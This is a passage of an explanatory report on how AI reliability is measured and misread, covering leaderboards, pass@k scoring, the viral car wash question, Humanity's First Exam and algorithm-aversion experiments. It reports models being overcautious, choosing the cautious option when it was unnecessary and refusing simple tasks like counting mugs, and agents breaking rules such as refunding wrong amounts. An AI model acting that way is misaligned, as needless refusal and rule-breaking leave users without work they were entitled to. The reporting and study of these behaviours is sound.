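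Trying many variants is a sensible way to develop a model, because some really will be better than others. If the true scores in the example also varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best result would average about 75.3, while that model's true score would average about 72.6. The developer would have made a real improvement but overstated it by nearly three points. Choosing the model on one test and reporting its score on another would remove the exaggeration. For the Arena, Singh and colleagues instead recommend publishing the score of every version tested and letting nobody withdraw one.

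Private testing also gives companies more of the Arena's questions to learn from. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test designed to resemble the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. The model had learned what Arena voters like without memorising any answers, and a buyer who wanted something else would learn little from its higher rating.

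Even without hidden testing, a small lead can be meaningless. Yang and Chen compared 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average accuracy on six tests. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to rule out chance. Adjacent models in a list of 395 are bound to have similar scores, so this doesn't make the whole ranking worthless. The tenth model may well be better than the 200th, but there is seldom good reason to prefer it to the eleventh.

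### One model, several scores

An accurate, honestly reported and statistically precise score can still misstate how reliable an AI will be for a particular user, because the mix of cases in the test differs from the mix in that user's work.

Suppose a model gets 99% of routine cases right and 60% of rare ones. If *r* is the share of rare cases, its overall score is 99(1 − *r*) + 60*r*. On a test with 20% rare cases, it scores 91.2%. At a specialist clinic or a complaints desk where half of the cases are rare, the same model would get 79.5% right. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because the share of rare cases is different.

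The mix of routine and rare cases can also determine which of two models looks better. The second model in the table gets 95% of routine cases and 80% of rare ones right.

| Share of rare cases | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.2% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| 50% | 79.5% | 87.5% |

The first model scores higher overall when fewer than one in six cases are rare. An office with very few rare cases should probably choose it, unless errors in those cases do far more damage, while a specialist clinic should choose the second. If both relied on a leaderboard that shows only the average, they would choose the same model.

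This is the same base-rate problem that makes screenshots hard to interpret, but here the test's designers set the base rate, often unintentionally. Users can correct for this by reweighting, as Li and colleagues do, but only if the developer publishes a separate score for each kind of case. The dental practice could then weight the vendor's score for calls from parents with two children by the share of such calls it received last month. This assumes that the model does as well on the practice's own calls of each kind as it did on the test's.

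### Percentages that critics quote

People who distrust AI also cite headline percentages, the best known being the claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

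The report's 95% failure rate includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Of the organisations covered, 60% had evaluated AI tools built for a specific business task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put such a tool into regular use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. About one in four of those that ran a pilot therefore succeeded by this definition. General-purpose chatbots did much better, and nearly 40% of organisations reported deploying them.

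The study also judged success by what users and executives said in interviews, not by company accounts. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, that is only two or three of them, and sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

A failure rate of three in four would still be sobering, but both it and the 95% describe business results. A pilot can fail even when the AI's answers are right, because the tool doesn't fit into people's work or the budget runs out, so neither figure is evidence that the AI made errors. The report also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that AI pilots fail more often than other software projects.

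The other popular figure comes from a much better study. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

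The journalists judged each answer on several criteria, including accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, and 45% of the answers had a significant problem with at least one of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, with 31% of the answers having serious ones such as missing or misleading attributions. People often repeat the 45% figure as "AI gets the news wrong 45% of the time," but major problems with accuracy affected 20% of the answers.

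The broad definition is defensible. A made-up BBC source can do harm even if the claim attached to it is true, and an answer can mislead by leaving out context even if every sentence is accurate. But 45% is the wrong figure for someone who only wants to know how often the facts are wrong. It is also an average across products that differed widely. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, while the other three together averaged about a third.

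Like the benchmark scores in launch announcements, the figure needs a date and a comparison. The answers came from the versions available in spring 2025, which their makers have long since replaced. The study also didn't assess news summaries written by people the same way, so it can't show that readers would get fewer problems elsewhere.

### The case for repairing benchmarks

Benchmarks can go wrong in many ways, but they are still better evidence than screenshots. Benchmark designers have to choose the questions before seeing the answers, while someone who posts a screenshot chooses it because of the answer. A benchmark also lets people give different systems the same questions and repeat the test a year later. Its faults are easier to find too. OpenAI's engineers could go back through the problems in SWE-bench Verified one by one, but nobody can audit the conversations that never became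 screenshots.

A fixed test can show a lack of progress too. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech recognition benchmark from the US Defense Department's research agency, on which the most advanced AI of the day did no better than simple statistical methods. The result helped bring on a long slump in AI funding. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and set off the boom that led to today's models. Both results changed the minds of people who had expected otherwise.

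*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that benchmark-driven research has earned a Nobel Prize. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold proved its accuracy in a contest that scores predictions against shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so competitors can't have memorised the answers.

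The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks but still defends their use. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." Statistical theory required researchers to keep test questions private, but they put the questions online, and thousands of teams tuned their programs to get better scores. The programs' rankings still held up well on other data, even though the tuning should have made the results worthless.

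In the strongest demonstration Hardt cites, researchers built an image collection called ImageNot, filling it with noisy material from the web and making it as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. They then trained the leading model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet, but their accuracy did not carry over. Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings, not scores.

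That conclusion helps researchers who want to know which of two methods is better, but it doesn't settle the dental practice's decision. A ranking could help the practice choose between two assistants, but to decide whether to use either, it would need to know how many bookings they get wrong. Hardt says that kind of figure doesn't transfer.

Hardt also thinks that even the rankings may be wrong for language models. Outsiders do not know what a company's model was trained on, and a weaker model may rank higher because its training data was closer to the test. He proposes training every model on the same practice material before the test, as a teacher might do when some pupils have had private tutoring. This requires further training, which companies do not always let outsiders do.

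Combining many tasks into one ranking can also make the order of the best models depend on irrelevant ones. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads. Then two weak models enter and finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks, but between B and A on the third. A's places are now first, first and fourth, while B's are still second, second and first, so B takes the lead even though neither model has changed.

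Hardt regards it as an existential problem that people are running out of ways to check models that know more than they do. Using other models as judges is cheap, but the Max Planck article notes that they favour their own answers. Researchers can use a small number of human judgments to correct the results statistically, but when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would. Computer-checked proofs avoid this difficulty in mathematics, but there is no equivalent for news summaries.

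One part of the contamination problem now has a technical solution. Until recently, when an outside group tested a company's model, either the company saw the questions or the group got access to the model. Contracts could forbid misuse, but one side always had to trust the other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google, 2026) describes a trial in which neither side had to trust the other. The model answered the questions inside a sealed computing environment, and cryptographic checks let each side verify that the other could not see its material.

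OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, used unpublished questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used unpublished questions of its own. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried PySyft in 2024, but only with an old model and public questions, so the Google trial was the first in which both the model's owner and the testers had real secrets to protect.

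The announcement gives no scores, and Flash-Lite is a small model from an older generation, so the trial is evidence that the method works, but not that Gemini performs well. The method stops questions from leaking during a test, but it can't help if they were already public, and it doesn't affect whether they are fair or representative. It also makes an audit harder to arrange, because outsiders can't look for errors in the answer key without seeing the questions. Someone independent would have to check the questions before they go into the sealed environment.

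## Tests that repeat the question, including tests built from viral failures

Most benchmark scores come from asking each question once. Each answer may be right or wrong by chance, so the score can't show what would happen if someone asked again. Testers can find out by repeating every question and reporting two numbers.

*Pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts at a task, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

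pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Pass@*k* measures capability and rises as *k* grows, while pass^*k* measures consistency and falls. Testers average each figure over all the tasks in a test.

Suppose two booking assistants both score 97% on a test. One is erratic and gets each task right 97% of the time, while the other is steady and always succeeds at 97% of the tasks and always fails at the other 3%.

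| | Erratic assistant | Steady assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on one attempt | 97% | 97% |
| pass@4 | over 99.99% | 97% |
| pass^4 | 88.5% | 97% |

The steady assistant is usually better for unattended work, because a person can take over the bookings it always gets wrong. Anyone who can recognise a wrong answer is better off with the erratic assistant, because asking again will nearly always produce a right one. Even without a way to check, taking the majority of three answers would raise the erratic assistant's accuracy to 99.7%, but it would not change the steady assistant's accuracy.

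Pass^k measures success on repeats of the same task, so it doesn't describe a day of varied work. If a practice takes 20 different bookings a day, drawn at random from the tasks in the test, it has a 54% chance of a day without errors whichever assistant it uses.

Testers don't know *p*, so they estimate both figures from a limited number of attempts. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues ran each question six times and calculated what would happen if someone drew four of the six answers at random. If *c* of *n* answers are right, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the estimates are

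pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

If five of six answers are right, pass@4 is 100%, because any four answers include at least one right one. Pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers leave out the wrong one.

### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post drew 943 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes the two main reactions. Sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent, while AI's defenders blamed missing details in the question.

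Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through a single service, then used the joke as a test. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that Opper asked each model the question with no other instructions and made it choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Eleven of the 53 models chose "drive". Opper then asked each model ten more times.

| Right answers in ten attempts | Number of models |
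|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The average hardly changed with repetition, although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. The models were right 21% of the time in the single round and in 106 of the 530 later attempts, or 20%. In the later attempts, twenty models got the right answer at least once, but only five got it every time. Perplexity's Sonar was right in the single round, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten later attempts it gave the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. GLM-4.7 was wrong in the single round, then right in six of its ten later attempts.

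Even ten attempts leave a wide margin of error. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a model that answered correctly all ten times could still have a failure rate as high as 26%, and one that never did could have a success rate just as high. Wunderlich goes too far in concluding that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of them, and Jo got the right answer from it in 17 of 20 attempts by changing the instructions that came with the question.

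Opper also arranged a human comparison, which is rare for viral failures. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich, who had expected a higher figure, says people did better than 48 of the 53 models. The correct number is 46, since seven models scored at least eight out of ten.

GPT-5 answered correctly in seven of ten attempts, and Wunderlich describes it as about as reliable as the average person. Its accuracy was similar to that of the people surveyed, but the survey can't show how reliable any one person is. Perhaps 71.5% of people would say "drive" every time and the rest would always say "walk", or perhaps everyone gets it wrong about three times in ten. GPT-5's answers did vary from one attempt to the next.

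The human result also weakens the sceptics' favourite explanation, that only a machine with no grasp of the world could make this error. More than a quarter of people make it too, at least when they are choosing between two buttons and have little reason to think hard.

Critics who call the question ambiguous have a point, because it doesn't include the car's location, and someone whose car is already at the car wash should walk. But the reasons given in the wrong answers were saving fuel, the short distance and the environment, which don't suggest that the models read it this way. Claude Opus 4.5 even recommended walking there and then driving the car through the wash. When Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, it corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases, although the question was leading. Opper's forced choice prevented models from asking where the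 car was, but two IBM scientists doubted that users would want a chatbot that kept asking such things.

### What a better prompt fixed

Jo makes InterviewMate, an AI coach for job interviews, and noticed that it answered "drive" when ordinary chatbots answered "walk". To find out why, Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 parts of InterviewMate's instructions in different combinations and asked it the question 20 times with each. The distance in the question was 100 metres.

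| Instructions | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the parked car | 6 |
| Adviser, plus set out the situation, task, action and result in order | 17 |
| Adviser, plus both of these | 19 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 |

Having to state the task before answering helped far more than extra facts did. With that method alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures. The difference between 17 and 20 right answers is small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the last two additions helped.

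The method then failed in the product. Jo's *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the short instructions produced 100 right answers in 100 attempts. When Jo put the same method inside InterviewMate's real instructions, which were over 60 lines long, the model got none of 20 right with one user profile and six of 20 with another. The longer instructions included advice such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer before it had reasoned. One response recommended walking, then correctly explained that the car had to be there. Jo withdrew the earlier claim that the first study had validated the product's design.

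Both studies used one question and one company's models, but the reversal is a serious warning to anyone who tests a model by itself and then sells it as part of another product. A hundred attempts without a failure put the failure rate for that prompt below about 3%, but the same model failed at least 70% of the time with the instructions it would have in the product customers use.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

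A model may also answer "drive" because it tends to pick the cautious option, whether or not the car is needed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Model Says Walk* by removing the reason to drive. Someone who goes to the car wash only to buy a gift card can walk, so a model that still answers "drive" is not basing its answer on the need for the car.

Researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which the two versions differed by only a few words. In one pair, the second version replaced a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. They gave each version to ten models, seven times each. Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored ten out of ten on Opper's test, chose the cautious option almost every time it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't. It ranked first on the usual kind of accuracy and fourth when both halves of each pair counted. All ten models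 were overcautious more often than they missed a real obstacle.

Human raters were overcautious 10% of the time. That figure somewhat understates how often people are overcautious, because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which nearly all the raters had agreed. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did about as well as the raters overall.

The same team looked more closely at seven models whose internal probabilities can be inspected. They increased the distance to the car wash in steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model preferred walking. The preference for walking faded as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Distance would have made no difference if a model had understood that the trip was pointless without the car. The need for the car lowered the preference by a roughly constant amount, which was too small to change the answer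 at short distances in six of the seven models. Those six switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

This explanation is well supported. The models took the car into account, but as one consideration to weigh against the distance. The evidence covers seven open models, most of them fairly small, so it may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, obscured by irrelevant numbers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The models often knew the relevant facts when the researchers later asked about them without the surrounding task. But a direct question makes a fact easier to recall, so this doesn't prove that the models could have recalled it during the task. The researchers also revised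 and selected the tasks to make a strong model fail, so 54.8% is not an everyday success rate.

If the models have the knowledge and don't use it, better instructions should help, as they did for Jo. But instructions can also just make a model more cautious. Li and colleagues found a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points on a set of questions with hidden obstacles, but on the paired scenarios it didn't make the model better at telling when the obstacle was real. Jo never asked a version of the question in which walking was correct, so some of the improvement Jo saw may also have come from added caution.

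By the end of 2026, the original question was no longer much use for testing new models. Marina Danilevsky, one of the IBM scientists, said that models had already learned it from Reddit. Her remark was not a test result, but a good answer to a famous prompt is weak evidence, as with the pelican on the bicycle. Finding out whether current models still make this kind of mistake requires new questions.

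### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a large set of tests built from viral failures, on 24 November 2026. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared posts on X and Reddit of new models making elementary errors, and worked out which skills the errors involved. They then wrote new questions for each skill, so that models could not have seen the answers.

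Every question had to meet three criteria. *Simplicity* meant that the task and the error were easy to explain. *Relatability* meant that people could solve it with common sense or by looking, without special knowledge. *Shock value* meant that a failure would seem absurd in a model that can do so much else. The same qualities make screenshots of failures spread, but the test records every attempt, including the successes.

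One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. For each original question, or *seed*, the researchers wrote variants that tested the same skill but changed details such as names, order or layout.

The researchers then had four people attempt each of 315 seeds without a calculator or other aids, and kept the 251 that at least three of the four got right. An audit for ambiguous wording, wrong answers in the key and similar faults removed another 115, nearly half of those that remained. This is worrying because many benchmarks are never checked carefully. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four.

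The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, without tools. Their strictest measure applies pass^4 to a whole family, so a model gets credit only if it would answer each of the four questions correctly four times, or 16 correct answers in all.

| Model | One attempt | Same question, four out of four | Whole family, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
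| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and averaged 85.8% on whole families. The weakest model got more than two-thirds of single attempts right, but fewer than one in five whole families.

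Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail for lack of capability, because they solved practically every family at least once. But a model counts as having solved a family if it gets one right answer in 16 attempts spread over four different questions. The results for individual questions suggest a different explanation for the failures of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four attempts and 97.5% right all four times, so its results barely varied between attempts. It failed about 11 of the 544 questions almost every time, and those failures, spread over different families, account for nearly all of its lost marks. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost marks came from questions that a model failed in all six attempts and half from questions it sometimes got right.

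A question that a model always fails may be harder than the others in its family, or it may be faulty. In one family about positions in space, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, which produced 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three questions together produced 11 failures. The variant had passed the audit, but the human volunteers never tried it because they saw only the seeds. When Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the wrong answers, it judged about 3% of them possibly correct or defensible. That hardly affects a weak model's score, but the score of a model that fails only ten of 136 families would rise noticeably if two of those ten were faulty.

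The test doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models, either. On the seeds that made the final test, the volunteers were right 90.8% of the time on their single attempt, and 12 of the 18 models did better than that across the whole test. The selection favoured the volunteers, because the researchers dropped every seed that two or more of the four had missed. The researchers didn't ask anyone the same question four times. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each of four different questions right would have about a 68% chance of getting all four right on a single attempt at each.

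People and models fail at different things, which matters to anyone who has to check the answers. The volunteers were best at questions about pictures and worst at mathematics and logic, and the models were the other way round. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, often by miscounting or getting a direction wrong. In 8% of cases, a model gave the textbook answer to a famous puzzle, or accepted a false assumption, without noticing the changed detail. These errors are the most similar in the test to the car wash error, and current models still sometimes make them.

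### Why these are not everyday failure rates

Humanity's First Exam includes only questions that at least one model got wrong during screening, so it doesn't show that the best AI gets about one in 45 simple questions wrong in general. Five models each tried every candidate seed four times, and the researchers discarded a seed if all 20 answers were right. Each variant had to trip at least one of seven models in the same way.

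Such a filter can greatly raise the measured failure rate. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 attempts on 95% of simple questions and once in ten on the other 5%. Its overall failure rate is about 0.6%. In 20 attempts, one of the easier questions has only a 2% chance of producing a failure, and one of the harder questions has an 88% chance. If testers keep only the questions that produce a failure, the harder ones will make up 70% of the test, and the same model will fail 7% of the time, nearly 12 times its original rate.

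Kelly and colleagues say that their questions are not a sample of everyday ones. They add that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions, so they did not aim the filter specifically at those models. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the models tended to fail on the same questions. The mix is also unusual, because about 58% of the questions come with a picture, and most of those pictures are AI-generated. Everyday use also includes long conversations and difficult requests, and models may do worse on those than on any of these questions.

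The filter may also have affected the ranking. Of the seven models that screened the questions, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company share weaknesses, the test contains more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which could partly explain why OpenAI's did so well. But a Google model graded the answers, which could have favored Google's models.

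The scores also depend on how long the models can reason. At the lowest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on whole families fell from 92.4% to 74.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 67.6% to 35.3%, while Gemini 4 Neon's barely changed. More reasoning helped a lot with text and symbols but little with pictures. A company that tests a model on its highest setting and then runs it on a cheaper one should not expect the same reliability.

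Refusals also count as failures here. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which lowered its score on whole families by 4.4 points. It is reasonable to mark a model down for refusing to count mugs, but users who get a refusal know to look elsewhere, which they may not realize after a wrong answer.

Google has kept 432 of the questions private to limit contamination. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google also opened a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still fail. The contest will no doubt produce many striking failures that are useful for building the next test, but the number of entries will depend more on the prize money than on how often models fail.

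### Reliability apart from accuracy

A model's score on whole families is bound to rise as it gets more questions right, so it can't show whether reliability has improved by more or less than accuracy would predict. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to separate the two. They divide their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics:

- Four metrics cover consistency: whether an agent gets the same result each time, chooses the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money.
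- Three cover robustness, by comparing normal accuracy with accuracy when tools break down, when data arrive in a different format, and when someone rewords the request.
- Three cover predictability: whether an agent that claims to be 80% sure is right 80% of the time, whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and a score that combines these.
- Two cover safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are.

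An agent can do well on one of the two confidence metrics and poorly on the other. If it is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that have to browse the web and handle files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They left out the airline test's other 24 tasks, in which other researchers had found errors. Each of the 15 models attempted each task five times under normal conditions. Further rounds used reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that failed a fifth of the time.

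Over two years of new models, overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but their results still varied from one attempt to the next. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the request, a weakness that testers would have missed if they had simulated only technical faults.

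Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how the researchers measure consistent outcomes. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the agent's score for the task is

(2*p* − 1)²

When a model goes from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time, it becomes more useful, but its consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0. The score returns to near 1 only when the model succeeds nearly every time. If newer models solve many hard tasks about half the time, their accuracy will rise while their consistency stays flat. Small models were often as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but part of the reason may be that small models fail the hard tasks every time, which counts as consistent.

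This doesn't make the metric wrong, because an agent that succeeds half the time is harder to rely on than one its owner knows can't do the job. But a low score doesn't mean that a newer model is worse to have.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because severe failures are rare and an average would hide them. For example, an agent could score 0.80 on each of those three dimensions and do something catastrophic in one task in 100. To get a safety score, they multiply the rate of violations by their average severity, which is 1 for the most serious kind, and subtract the result from 1. This agent would get 0.99, and including that figure would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85 despite the catastrophic failures.

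Even the separate safety score can hide such a case. Minor violations have a severity of 0.25, so an agent that commits one in every 25 tasks also gets 0.99. An airline would much prefer that agent to the one with the catastrophes. Anyone using these results should therefore check the number of severe violations, which the researchers also report, before the score. Recent models committed few severe violations. Their most common violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

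The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks are very few for measuring rare events. The researchers used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and a different one might have changed the results. An AI judge decided what counted as a violation. Where possible, the researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent than these. Readers found a mistake in how an earlier version of the paper calculated consistent outcomes, and the researchers have since corrected it.

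The study's newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and all three companies have released better ones since. Humanity's First Exam gives some idea of the change. Accuracy on single attempts rose from 87.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and the score on whole families rose from 54.2% to 86.9%. Neither model was used to screen the questions. For anyone who asks short questions, this is a large gain in dependability, even if much of it follows from better accuracy. These results are weaker evidence about agents, which take many steps, use tools that may break and can do damage.

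Repeated testing can start from a real event as well as from a benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident from one of its own 2026 tests under varied conditions to measure how often the behaviour recurred.

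## Experiments on how people weigh examples and numbers

Most people see the results of AI reliability tests as a headline percentage and the failures as screenshots. Psychologists and economists have run controlled experiments on how people respond to numbers and examples. The persuasion experiments mostly cover other subjects, such as health campaigns, while later experiments directly test how people react to machines.

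### Stories and statistics

*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 61 papers comparing how well anecdotes and statistics persuade. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged because the threat was severe, the issue was their health, or they were affected themselves. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the issue was not about health, or it affected somebody else. These results contradict the claim, often made by people who complain about viral failures, that a good story always beats a statistic.

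Whether statistics or stories persuade more also depends on the outcome measured. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis aimed at people who design health campaigns, statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. The proposed explanation is that beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on thinking, and intentions more on feeling.

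The two results conflict slightly, because the second found that statistics influenced beliefs more than anecdotes did even in health, where Freling and colleagues would expect anecdotes to have more influence. This may be partly because "persuaded" can mean either believing something or deciding to act on it. Someone who reads about a chatbot that missed a stroke might accept the published error rate and still decide never to ask the chatbot about a headache.

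Neither meta-analysis supports the claim that stories are always more persuasive than statistics. An office manager choosing software to sort invoices is in the situation where statistics should be persuasive. But both meta-analyses measure persuasion, and people can be persuaded of a false belief as easily as a true one. To find out whether people react too strongly or too weakly to stories and statistics, researchers need a task with a right answer.

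### People who watched an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the classic experiments of this kind. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real former students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, another made 15 predictions and then saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

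The model was more accurate than the people in all five studies, which had a total of 2,367 participants. Yet participants who had seen the model make predictions had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than a person. The same happened when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so pride in their own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

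Losing some confidence in a model after seeing its errors is reasonable, especially for anyone who expected it to be nearly perfect. But it was a mistake to then choose a person whose forecasts had larger errors. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same error.

Later work showed that this aversion is not universal. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. It also describes earlier studies in which people trusted friends more than software to recommend books, films and jokes, so the preference depends partly on the task.

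*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews several other qualifications. People tend to be indifferent between a human adviser and an algorithm when they know nothing about either's record. One experiment found no extra loss of trust in an algorithm that was able to learn. People can also lose confidence in a machine without blaming it much. They reacted less negatively to a company when its algorithm had caused harm than when its staff had.

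### From one answer to the next

The admissions model did one job, so its record on 15 students was a fair guide to the next ten. Someone who uses a chatbot has to guess how well it will answer one kind of question from its answer to another kind. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the pattern of these guesses the *human generalisation function*. The function takes a question, the model's answer and a second question, and gives the probability people assign to the model answering the second question correctly.

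In one study, researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change minds. A program trained on the responses predicted that a wrong answer would change people's estimates 46% of the time and a right answer 32%.

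People generalised about the model much as they would about a person. For example, an error in chemistry made them doubt its knowledge of metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy did not change what they expected of its arithmetic. Generalising this way often misleads people about AI. One model, for instance, correctly tracked which footballers had swapped positions, then failed on a nearly identical puzzle.

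Vafa and colleagues show how a better model can get a larger share of questions wrong in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who understands the first model asks it only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The user assumes that the second model can do all mathematics and asks it equal numbers of questions on the three subjects, so it gets a third of them wrong.

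They also looked for this effect in eight real models. If *b* is the probability that people assign to a correct answer, and *y* is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, people's score for each question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

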